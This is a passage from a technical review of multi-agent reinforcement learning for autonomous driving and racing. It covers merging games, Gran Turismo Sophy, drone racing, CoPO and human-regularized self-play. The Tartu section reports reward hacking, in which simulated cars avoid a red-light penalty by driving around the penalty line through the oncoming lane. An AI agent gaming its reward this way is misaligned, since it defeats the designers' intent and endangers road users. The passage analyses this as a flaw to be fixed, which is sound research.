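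These are equal when 13g = 3, so in this equilibrium each car goes with probability 3/13 (about 23%). Its expected payoff is 3/13 − 1 = −10/13 (about −0.77). The cars crash in 5.3% of encounters, both wait in 59.2%, and merge smoothly in only 35.5%. As in the attention example, self-play settles at the rate where both choices have the same expected payoff. Taking turns would give each car an average payoff of 1, so these drivers would benefit greatly from a rule that assigns the roles.

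Now suppose A can see whether B has started to move, and goes only if B hasn't. At first B always yields, so A goes first and earns 2. Then B learns to accelerate sooner and take the gap. A's policy hasn't changed, but it now yields and earns 0. The cars never collide and both always arrive, so a success rate based on crashes and arrivals stays at 100%. But A's current return has fallen from 2 to 0, and so has its best attainable return, because A would lose 10 points if it went anyway. B's return has risen by the same amount that A's fell, as in a zero-sum game.

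However, a more assertive co-player isn't always worse for A. When the cars choose simultaneously, A's best expected payoff is 2 if B always yields, −0.77 if B goes 3/13 of the time, and 0 if B always goes. A driver who always goes is predictable, so A can wait, but when B goes only occasionally, A risks a crash by going or a standoff by waiting.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Racing makes similar demands on steering and braking, but each car gains by getting ahead of the others. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an early landmark agent that researchers at Sony AI trained to race in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport.

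The racing agent's main reward was for progress along the track. It learned to follow fast opponents instead of racing them, because following earned reward without risking a collision. The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. When two cars are less than 20 metres apart, one car's added reward equals the other's penalty, so this part of the reward is zero-sum.

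Collisions were harder to handle. Human stewards judge from context which contact is unfair, but the game gave the agent only a signal that contact had occurred. When the researchers tried to assign blame more precisely, stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, they penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They also penalized it for running into the car ahead, in proportion to the square of the difference in speed. On the fastest track, raising the general penalty alone made the agent timid, so they added a penalty for unsporting contact, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

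Training the agent only against copies of itself, known as self-play, was also not enough. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would, and an agent that doesn't expect this hits the car in front and receives a penalty. Wurman and colleagues note that in Go or chess, one player's mistake doesn't get the other penalized. They instead trained the agent against a mixture of policies from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. An agent that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

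An agent needs an opponent's unwitting help to learn some skills. To overtake by using another car's slipstream, it has to follow that car closely down a long straight, which may not happen in a race. If the opponent always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The researchers worked with a retired competitive driver to identify important situations of this kind, then recreated them with scripted opponents that kept to a chosen line.

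In July 2021, Gran Turismo Sophy beat three top players' lap times in solo trials. But when four copies of it raced as a team against four of the world's best players, the humans won by 86 points to 70. The researchers then revised the training, enlarged the network and improved the mix of opponents. In October their agent won the rematch by 104 points to 52. Points depended on finishing position and totalled 156 in both matches, so one team could gain points only if the other lost them.

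The July results suggest that fast laps alone do not win races. The rematch doesn't show how much the better opponents helped, because the researchers changed several things at once. Racing against people also remained different from racing against copies. On the fastest track, eight copies could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but starts with human drivers were always chaotic. For the rematch, the researchers began with a policy that handled the start well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

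### Training against rivals or alone

Several recent experiments compare agents trained against opponents with agents trained alone. Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used one-tenth-scale model racing cars. They trained one agent with four slower cars on the track and another with none, and rewarded neither for overtaking. In tests with physical cars, the agent trained with others overtook successfully in 87% of attempts, compared with 56% for the agent trained alone. The car ahead could drive at only half the speed of the car behind, so the test measured the ability to pass a slow car rather than beat an equal rival.

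Even in this contest, the cars shared an interest in avoiding a crash. All the agents overtook learned drivers more successfully than they overtook cars that followed a simple rule of steering towards the widest gap. Steiner and colleagues observed that the learned drivers helped to avoid collisions while another car was passing them.

A rival can also make speed worthwhile. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones to race each other in pairs through a series of gates. A drone received 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind its opponent, and 50 for finishing a lap first. A lap had six gates on both tracks, so a drone that led throughout earned 110 points for the lap and its follower 30, before small penalties for crashes and abrupt turns. A drone training alone with the same reward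 was always in the lead, so it had much less reason to hurry.

The researchers compared this method with the usual one, in which a drone trains alone and earns reward for progress towards the next gate. On tracks without obstacles, the drones that trained with a rival won 50 of 50 simulated races on one track and 42 of 50 on the other. They also slowed down after their opponent crashed, when they no longer had to take risks to stay ahead. On the harder track, a drone's average speed fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed through the last gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4.

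The reward also did not penalize a drone for making its opponent crash. In one real race, the leading drone took a wide path into a gate and forced the other to the outside, where it hit the frame. But close racing is risky for both drones. The competitively trained drone won none of three real races against a weaker policy that it had not trained with. It crashed twice while clearly ahead and once as both drones rushed into a gate at the start.

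With more drones in the air, the results become less favourable to pure speed. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 64,000 races between four drones, drawn from policies with different training:

| Training | Average lap | Performance in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, unable to observe opponents | 4.93 s | Most first places, but failed to finish most races |
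| Four policies learning together | 5.02 s | Safer than training alone, but poor with unfamiliar opponents |
| Against its own past versions | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race distance on average |
| Against its past versions and drones trained in the first two ways | 4.96 s | Highest completion rate, and rarely last |

The last method, a form of league training like AlphaStar's, led to half as many collisions as training a policy alone and added only 0.03 seconds to the average lap. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot who cares only about first place might still prefer the policy trained alone.

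This seems to contradict the results from two-drone races, where the drones trained with a rival nearly always beat those trained for progress alone. But the experiments used different rewards. Pasumarti and colleagues rewarded being ahead, while the reward in the four-drone study had an adjustable term for keeping a distance from other drones. A four-drone race also has more opponents to hit. When four copies of a policy trained alone raced each other, they all took the same path and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate.

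The league-trained drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. He completed all ten trials when flying alone, but in five races against a single drone he covered only 53% of the distance on average before crashing. The drone finished all five. According to Geles and colleagues, Schaepper was usually behind and took greater risks to catch up. A faster rival made his task harder partly by changing how he flew. This evidence comes from one pilot and a few races.

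### Giving weight to other drivers' rewards

Researchers can make traffic more cooperative by counting other drivers' rewards as well as a driver's own. The usual method borrows the idea of *social value orientation* from psychology, which describes how much a person values other people's outcomes relative to their own. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the reward as

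R = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (others' reward),

where an angle φ of 0° makes a driver purely selfish and 90° purely altruistic. According to the paper, neither extreme is best for traffic as a whole. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses the same range of attitudes in the reward for a car that merges from a slip road.

*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) instead defines four types of driver by the weights they give to their own reward and to other people's. The merging game shows what difference these weights could make. Below, both cars are of the same type and randomise as before, and the last column counts only a car's own original payoff:

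| Type of driver | Weights (own, other's) | Goes | Crashes | Smooth merges | Standoffs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | ½, −½ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | −10 |
| Egoistic | 1, 0 | 23.1% | 5.3% | 35.5% | 59.2% | −0.77 |
| Prosocial | ½, ½ | 15.4% | 2.4% | 26.0% | 71.6% | −0.69 |
| Altruistic | 0, 1 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14.2% | 85.2% | −0.77 |

The competitive drivers always crash because they care only about the difference between the two payoffs. A crash hurts both equally, so it doesn't change the difference, while a driver who yields might fall behind. A racing reward based only on relative position would have the same flaw, which is one reason to penalize collisions separately.

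Among the other types, crashes and smooth merges both become rarer as drivers care more about each other. The altruists keep offering each other the gap and end up with the same average payoff as the egoists. The prosocial drivers do slightly better than either, but far worse than cars that take turns.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, tested this idea in five simulated environments with 10 to 40 cars at the start. They mixed each car's own reward with the average reward of cars within 10 metres. Their method, CoPO, also learns the angle φ. It repeatedly adjusts the angle in the direction that improves the average reward of all the cars. These are the percentages of cars that reached their destinations:

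| What each car maximized | Roundabout | Junction | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| The average for nearby cars | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
| The average for all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoPO's learned mixture | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |

The learned mixture did best everywhere, but the clearest gain was at the junction, which had no traffic lights and where selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked it for everyone. At the roundabout, the gain was within the variation between training runs. Peng and colleagues also measured safety by the number of serious failures, and efficiency by successes minus failures per unit of time. CoPO did best on both overall, so its safety did not come from slowing traffic down. But the size of these gains is hard to judge because the results were scaled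 separately for each environment.

The researchers say training failed because, with 40 cars on the road, a car's own crash has only a small effect on the average, so the car can't easily learn which of its actions helped. The zeros in the third row therefore don't show that concern for everyone is harmful. Nearby cars are easier to learn from because a driver's actions affect them more directly.

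When the researchers held the angle φ near zero, the success rate was lower than CoPO's in all five environments. In ordinary CoPO training, φ gradually rose, so the cars learned to give more weight to their neighbours. These results support the conclusion that moderate concern for others helps the whole group, at least in crowded places where cars have to negotiate.

### Do assertive drivers gain at the expense of others?

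The merging game suggests that assertive drivers can benefit, but not always at the expense of those who yield. Suppose a share x of drivers always go and the rest always yield. An assertive driver earns 2 − 12x on average, and a yielding driver earns x − 1. If 5% of drivers are assertive, they average 1.4 and the yielding drivers average −0.95. This is slightly better than the −1 that yielding drivers would earn if everyone yielded, because an assertive driver ends the standoff. Once assertive drivers make up 3/13 of the population, they crash into each other so often that they do no better than yielding drivers.

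The driver who loses is one like A, who would have gone first if B had waited. The result also depends on the payoffs. If drivers lost 3 points instead of none when they gave way to an assertive driver, perhaps because they had to brake hard, each additional assertive driver would make the yielding drivers worse off.

*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives a similar example from a motorway. An egoistic driver who wants to avoid the effort of braking or steering keeps a constant speed and leaves a merging car to solve the problem, while a prosocial driver may slow down or change lanes. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models a traffic bottleneck where vehicles weigh their own delay against the burden they impose on everyone else.

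Some of the experiments also suggest this. The drones that trained alone and never gave way took the most first places, although they were also slightly faster. Peng and colleagues describe cutting in as a competitive behaviour that benefits only the car that does it and can force others to brake suddenly. Cars cut in even in their CoPO traffic. In one example the other car gave way, and in another it kept to its path and the two crashed. *CounterPlay*'s starting policy also scored higher in its aggressive style, though any harm to other vehicles is unknown.

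On the other hand, the drones that never gave way failed to finish most of their races, and the selfish cars blocked their own junction. Assertive traffic can also be easier to drive in than hesitant traffic, as the BehaviorBench scores among aggressive and cautious cars showed. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) explores whether self-interested vehicles can learn behavior that benefits traffic as a whole.

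Peng and colleagues trained all the cars in a group with the same method, so their results show that a group of selfish cars does worse than a group of considerate ones. They do not show that a single selfish car would do worse in a considerate group. In the merging game it would do better, which gives each owner a reason to choose a selfish car even if everyone would prefer considerate traffic.

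A related test suggests that considerate drivers can cope with cars that don't share their training. The researchers replaced up to three-quarters of the cars with rule-based ones that could change lanes and brake in an emergency. At the tollgate, replacing a quarter of the cars reduced the success rate from 82.9% to 43.6% for selfish training, but only from 86.1% to 85.7% for CoPO. With three-quarters replaced, CoPO still did better than selfish training in four of the five environments. In the car park, where cars often have to make room for each other, its success rate fell to 38.5%, compared with 49.7% for selfish training.

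## What driving behaviour does self-play produce, and how can it be changed?

In self-play, a car trains among copies of itself and learns whatever behaviour raises its own reward. It learns to merge without crashing, but not to stop at a stop sign on an empty road, because stopping takes time and there is nobody to hit. It learns to stop there only if the reward penalizes running the sign or the training includes data on how people drive.

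Cars learn from the crash penalty that when two of them approach a junction at the same moment, one has to give way. But they avoid the penalty whichever car gives way, so they can settle on a habit unrelated to the signs.

### Gigaflow's method on a map of Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Laur Sisask, Ardi Tampuu and Tambet Matiisen of the University of Tartu, examines these habits. The researchers largely followed Gigaflow's training method, but used a map of their own city with 436 km of lanes. Each episode lasted 20 to 40 seconds and put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres across. Other vehicles stood at the roadside, and pedestrians crossed along fixed paths without reacting to anyone. The reward covered waypoints, collisions, red lights, comfort and lane position.

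They trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on a single graphics processor. One was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which got through 57 years of driving. The other was a simpler network that ran faster and got through 630 years. These are their scores on three sets of CARLA routes, where the driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions:

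| CARLA routes | Simpler network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The gap is very large, but the comparison is uneven because Gigaflow trained on CARLA's own maps, with about ten times as many parameters and far more driving. We can't tell from the scores which of these differences mattered, so the individual failures are more informative.

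### Giving way without right of way

The cars often ran stop signs in CARLA. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or had no vehicle that the car needed to interact with. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

So the cars had mostly learned the purpose of a stop sign without learning that they must always stop. The percentages don't show how often a car is dangerous at a stop sign, because they leave out the times it stopped correctly. The researchers also partly caused this outcome by not penalizing cars for crossing stop lines or give-way lines. They made that choice because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

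A second test shows more clearly that give-way lines had little effect on the policy's driving. It used 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, set up so that the two would collide if both kept their speed. The policy drove both cars and there were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one of the 63. The cars must have used something else to settle who went first, perhaps their speeds or distances from the junction. That works when the same policy drives both cars, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

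The car's treatment of pedestrians was similarly mixed. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. Someone who waits poses no risk of a collision, so the reward gives the car little incentive to stop. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. The paper counts both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%, though a pedestrian might be uncomfortable with a car passing close behind.

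The policy was much better at turning from the correct lane. In 128 scenes where it started in the wrong lane, it failed to change lanes in time only once. It usually moved over early for right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn.

### Stand-offs and a way round the red light

The cars also learned to overtake, using the oncoming lane if necessary. In CARLA, a trained car sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither moved, because CARLA's rule-based car had no way to resolve the situation and the trained car didn't back out. Cars got stuck in 17% of the CARLA runs, either like this or by stopping partway through a tight turn.

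Sisask and colleagues think their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles, and the collisions partly support this. Of the transformer's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA, three happened in the oncoming lane during overtaking, five were side-swipes, and two happened because the car didn't yield at a four-way stop. But in three others, another vehicle rear-ended it.

Some cars learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses reward if it touches the line. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can drive around it and enter the junction without a penalty. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The researchers estimate that it accounts for 16% of the 110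 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently and also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

An additional penalty for driving through the junction on red would close the loophole. But Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights even though its reward appears to have been similar, and the researchers can't explain why. They also can't simply add a penalty for failing to yield at a give-way line, because they haven't found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded.

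### Choosing a driving style after training

Reward conditioning, in which the network receives randomly drawn reward weights as an input, also lets a researcher change how a trained car drives without retraining it. The researcher sets the weights to match the desired style. *CounterPlay* notes that this lets a single Gigaflow policy drive cautiously or assertively on demand.

The Tartu researchers analysed the last tenth of the transformer's training to check whether the weights changed the driving. Collision weights ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Both vehicles had a weight below 0.1 in 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. One vehicle had a weight that low in fewer than a fifth of pairs but 49% of collisions. If the 49% includes the pairs in which both weights were low, one vehicle with a low weight multiplied the risk of a collision by nearly 4, and two multiplied it by about 13. This is close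 to the crossing example, in which the two drivers' error rates multiply.

Behaviour doesn't change evenly with the reward weights. Vehicles with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement. A weight can also only strengthen or weaken something already in the reward. These drivers can't be set to obey give-way lines, because no part of their reward depends on those lines.

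Conditioning can also reduce performance. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) compared ordinary self-play with a version that used Gigaflow-style conditioning on three reward weights. The goal score fell from 99.29% to 94.70%, making the shortfall from a perfect score about seven times as large. A different design, which gave each car a neutral or probing role instead of reward weights, scored 99.41%. Some kinds of conditioning therefore don't reduce success, though roles offer less control than separate weights for each goal. Distelzweig and colleagues add that conditioning still requires reward design, because researchers have to find the right range to draw the weights from.

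### Half an hour of human driving

Recordings of people driving contain many habits that are hard to write into a reward, such as how much room to leave or which side to keep to. However, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that recordings cover a limited range of situations, and that a driver trained only to imitate them often gets no feedback on the results of its own actions. Several researchers have therefore kept self-play and added a penalty for driving unlike people, as others had done for Diplomacy.

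Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, introduced an early version for driving, called Human-Regularized PPO. (PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of this work.) They first trained a network, τ, to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then froze it and trained the self-play policy π with an additional penalty, the *KL divergence* between the two:

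D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) · ln[τ(a | o) / π(a | o)],

where the sum runs over the possible actions a and o is what the car observes. The penalty is zero if the policy chooses each action as often as the imitator does. It is large if the policy hardly ever does something that people often do.

The narrow passage from earlier shows why this helps. Suppose the imitator keeps right 90% of the time. A policy that keeps right 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, and one that keeps left 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.82. Both policies pass their own copies almost every time, so the ordinary reward doesn't favour either, and even a small penalty tips training towards the human convention. If copying one of the imitator's mistakes would cause a crash, the much larger loss of reward can still outweigh the penalty.

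Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the drivers in 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human movements. With the penalty, the share of goals reached rose from 67.4% to 76.3%, and the collision rate fell from 27.3% to 14.7%. The imitator alone reached only 44% of its goals. On the training scenes, the penalty reduced the average distance from the recorded human paths by 60% and the share of goals reached by about one percentage point. The collision rates in the new scenes are still very high. The policies had trained on only 200 scenes, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that they were still improving when training stopped.

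Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea in a much faster simulator. Their method, *spiced self-play*, trained on up to 50,000 scenes and 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was just +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. To find out how much human data the method needs, they varied the amount used to train the imitator. These are the results among replayed human traffic in new scenes:

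| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 60 times as much data didn't reduce them further. But the cars also left the road about twice as often, so the share of safe arrivals hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) falling from 23% to 2%. Serious injuries become much more likely above that level. Based on the published counts, these more severe collisions fell from about 50 to one per 10,000 scenes.

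The cars also slowed down, with the average trip taking 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. The researchers explain that self-play drivers hurry because a reward is worth less the later it comes, whereas people aim to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. In the videos, the spiced drivers follow at a greater distance, cut in less and yield more at junctions.

The test probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, since log replay favours drivers that keep to human paths. In the 200 most interactive scenes, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in IDM traffic, which, unlike replayed traffic, reacts to other vehicles.

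The variety of training scenes mattered even more than human data. Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000, without any imitation penalty, reduced at-fault collisions from 46% to 5% in the same 200 scenes with replayed traffic. The training scenes come from recordings of real traffic, but the recordings supply only the road, the starting positions and the destinations.

### A larger model of human traffic

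The imitator in spiced self-play is a small network trained on limited data. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger reference model, trained on the full set of Waymo recordings. This model predicts each road user's next movement from the whole scene, much as a language model predicts the next word. But each self-play car receives information only about what is within 50 metres.

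Training uses the reference model in two ways. First, the car earns a reward of ln π_ref(a | s) for each action, where π_ref(a | s) is the probability that the reference model gives to action a in scene s, so likelier actions earn more. Second, training penalizes the KL divergence D(π ‖ π_ref) between the two models. This mainly discourages the car from doing things people rarely do, whereas the earlier penalty, which had the two models in the opposite order, mainly discouraged it from leaving out things people often do.

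Chang and colleagues measured human likeness with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. It compares the speed, acceleration, spacing and road position of simulated road users with those of recorded ones and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. In one set of tests, the ordinary reward alone gave 0.70, adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. At a fork, some people turn left and others turn right. Rewarding the likeliest action pushes every car the same way, while the KL penalty preserves both choices by matching the whole distribution of human actions.

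In the main comparison, self-play scored 0.710, Human-Regularized PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The reference model scored 0.766, but SPACeR is smaller (about 65,000 parameters, compared with 3.2 million) and faster (212 simulated scenes per second, compared with 22.5), which makes it useful as traffic for testing other planners. A self-play policy trained with a small reference model that scored only 0.64 still scored 0.73, so a better reference model improves the policy only slightly.

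The similarity score has a serious flaw, which Chang and colleagues point out. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park and SPACeR's car continued along the road. Both choices were reasonable, but the score penalized SPACeR's car for differing from the recording. If sensor errors make a recorded car appear to leave the road, a simulated car even scores higher for leaving the road too.

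### Different bodies and rewards for different road users

A more realistic simulator can also make agents behave more like humans. Gigaflow uses the same vehicle physics for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave each type its own physics, actions and rewards, and trained them all together without recordings of human driving.

Pedestrians choose a walking speed and direction and can stop instantly. They get no reward for following a lane but lose a little reward for stepping into the road, so they tend to wait at the kerb and only occasionally jaywalk. Cyclists prefer the edge of the lane. A car loses twice as much reward for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting another car. The three types of agent share the part of the network that processes the scene but have separate parts for memory and choosing actions.

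The researchers then made the types alike again to see which differences mattered. These are the similarity scores on a 2024 version of the Waymo test:

| Version | All road users | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate physics and rewards | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Shared physics | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Shared rewards | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
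| Both shared | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

Either change alone made little difference, but together they lowered the overall score by 0.035. Surprisingly, the score fell most for cars. In the versions with shared physics, everyone moved according to the pedestrian model, including the cars. Gigaflow instead uses the car model for everyone, so this comparison doesn't show exactly what Gigaflow loses by using a single model. On a 2023 version of the test, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619.

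SHRED, which uses no human demonstrations, also scored slightly higher than SPACeR on the 2024 version, 0.721 to 0.717. SPACeR better matched how people position themselves on the road. SHRED's road users varied much more from run to run, which is useful for testing a planner against more than one possible future.

The training also made cars better at dealing with other road users. On InterPlan's official set of 80 difficult scenes, SHRED's driver scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for a driver trained among learning cars and scripted pedestrians, with no cyclists. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. Training with pedestrians who learn to react evidently improves a car's driving more than training with scripted ones, although the cyclists may explain part of the gain.

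SHRED avoids the need for human demonstrations by putting more human knowledge into its rewards, such as the rules that cyclists should keep to the edge and pedestrians should avoid the road. The SHRED paper acknowledges that customs not written into the rewards or physics, such as detailed right-of-way rules, may still not appear.

### What human likeness costs

The methods have different costs, and the studies measure them in different ways:

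| Method | Human driving data | Human likeness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward conditioning | None | No comparable figure | Goal score fell from 99.3% to 94.7% in one study |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 30 minutes | Distance from human paths fell by 60% | Goals reached fell by about 1 point |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | Similarity rose from 0.680 to 0.725 | Safe arrivals unchanged, but trips took 68% longer |
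| SPACeR | Reference model trained on 500,000 scenes | Similarity rose from 0.710 to 0.741 | No success rate in the main comparison |
| SHRED | None | Similarity rose from 0.686 to 0.721 | InterPlan score rose from 54.2 to 67.5 |

The similarity scores can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different versions of the test and different starting policies. SHRED's two gains also come from separate comparisons, one with shared physics and rewards and the other in which only cars learned.

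Using a modest amount of human data appears to reduce success only slightly. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also tested SMART, the imitation network from BehaviorBench, in a version trained on 52 days of recordings. It was the most human-like driver in their study, with a similarity score of 0.755, but it arrived safely in only 65% of scenes with replayed traffic. It also caused more than twice as many collisions as the spiced driver trained with half an hour of data.

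The results from the five studies behind this table, the Tartu study, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' work on Gigaflow all come from simulation. The *DriveZero* team has tried its system on a small fleet of real cars, but without a comparison that would show what self-play contributed. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results transfer to real roads.

The Tartu researchers intend to put a policy on the road, but say that theirs still crashes and leaves the road too often. It has also trained only with perfect information about the vehicles around it. A real car's sensors make mistakes and can't detect objects behind walls, so the researchers plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to the simulation first.
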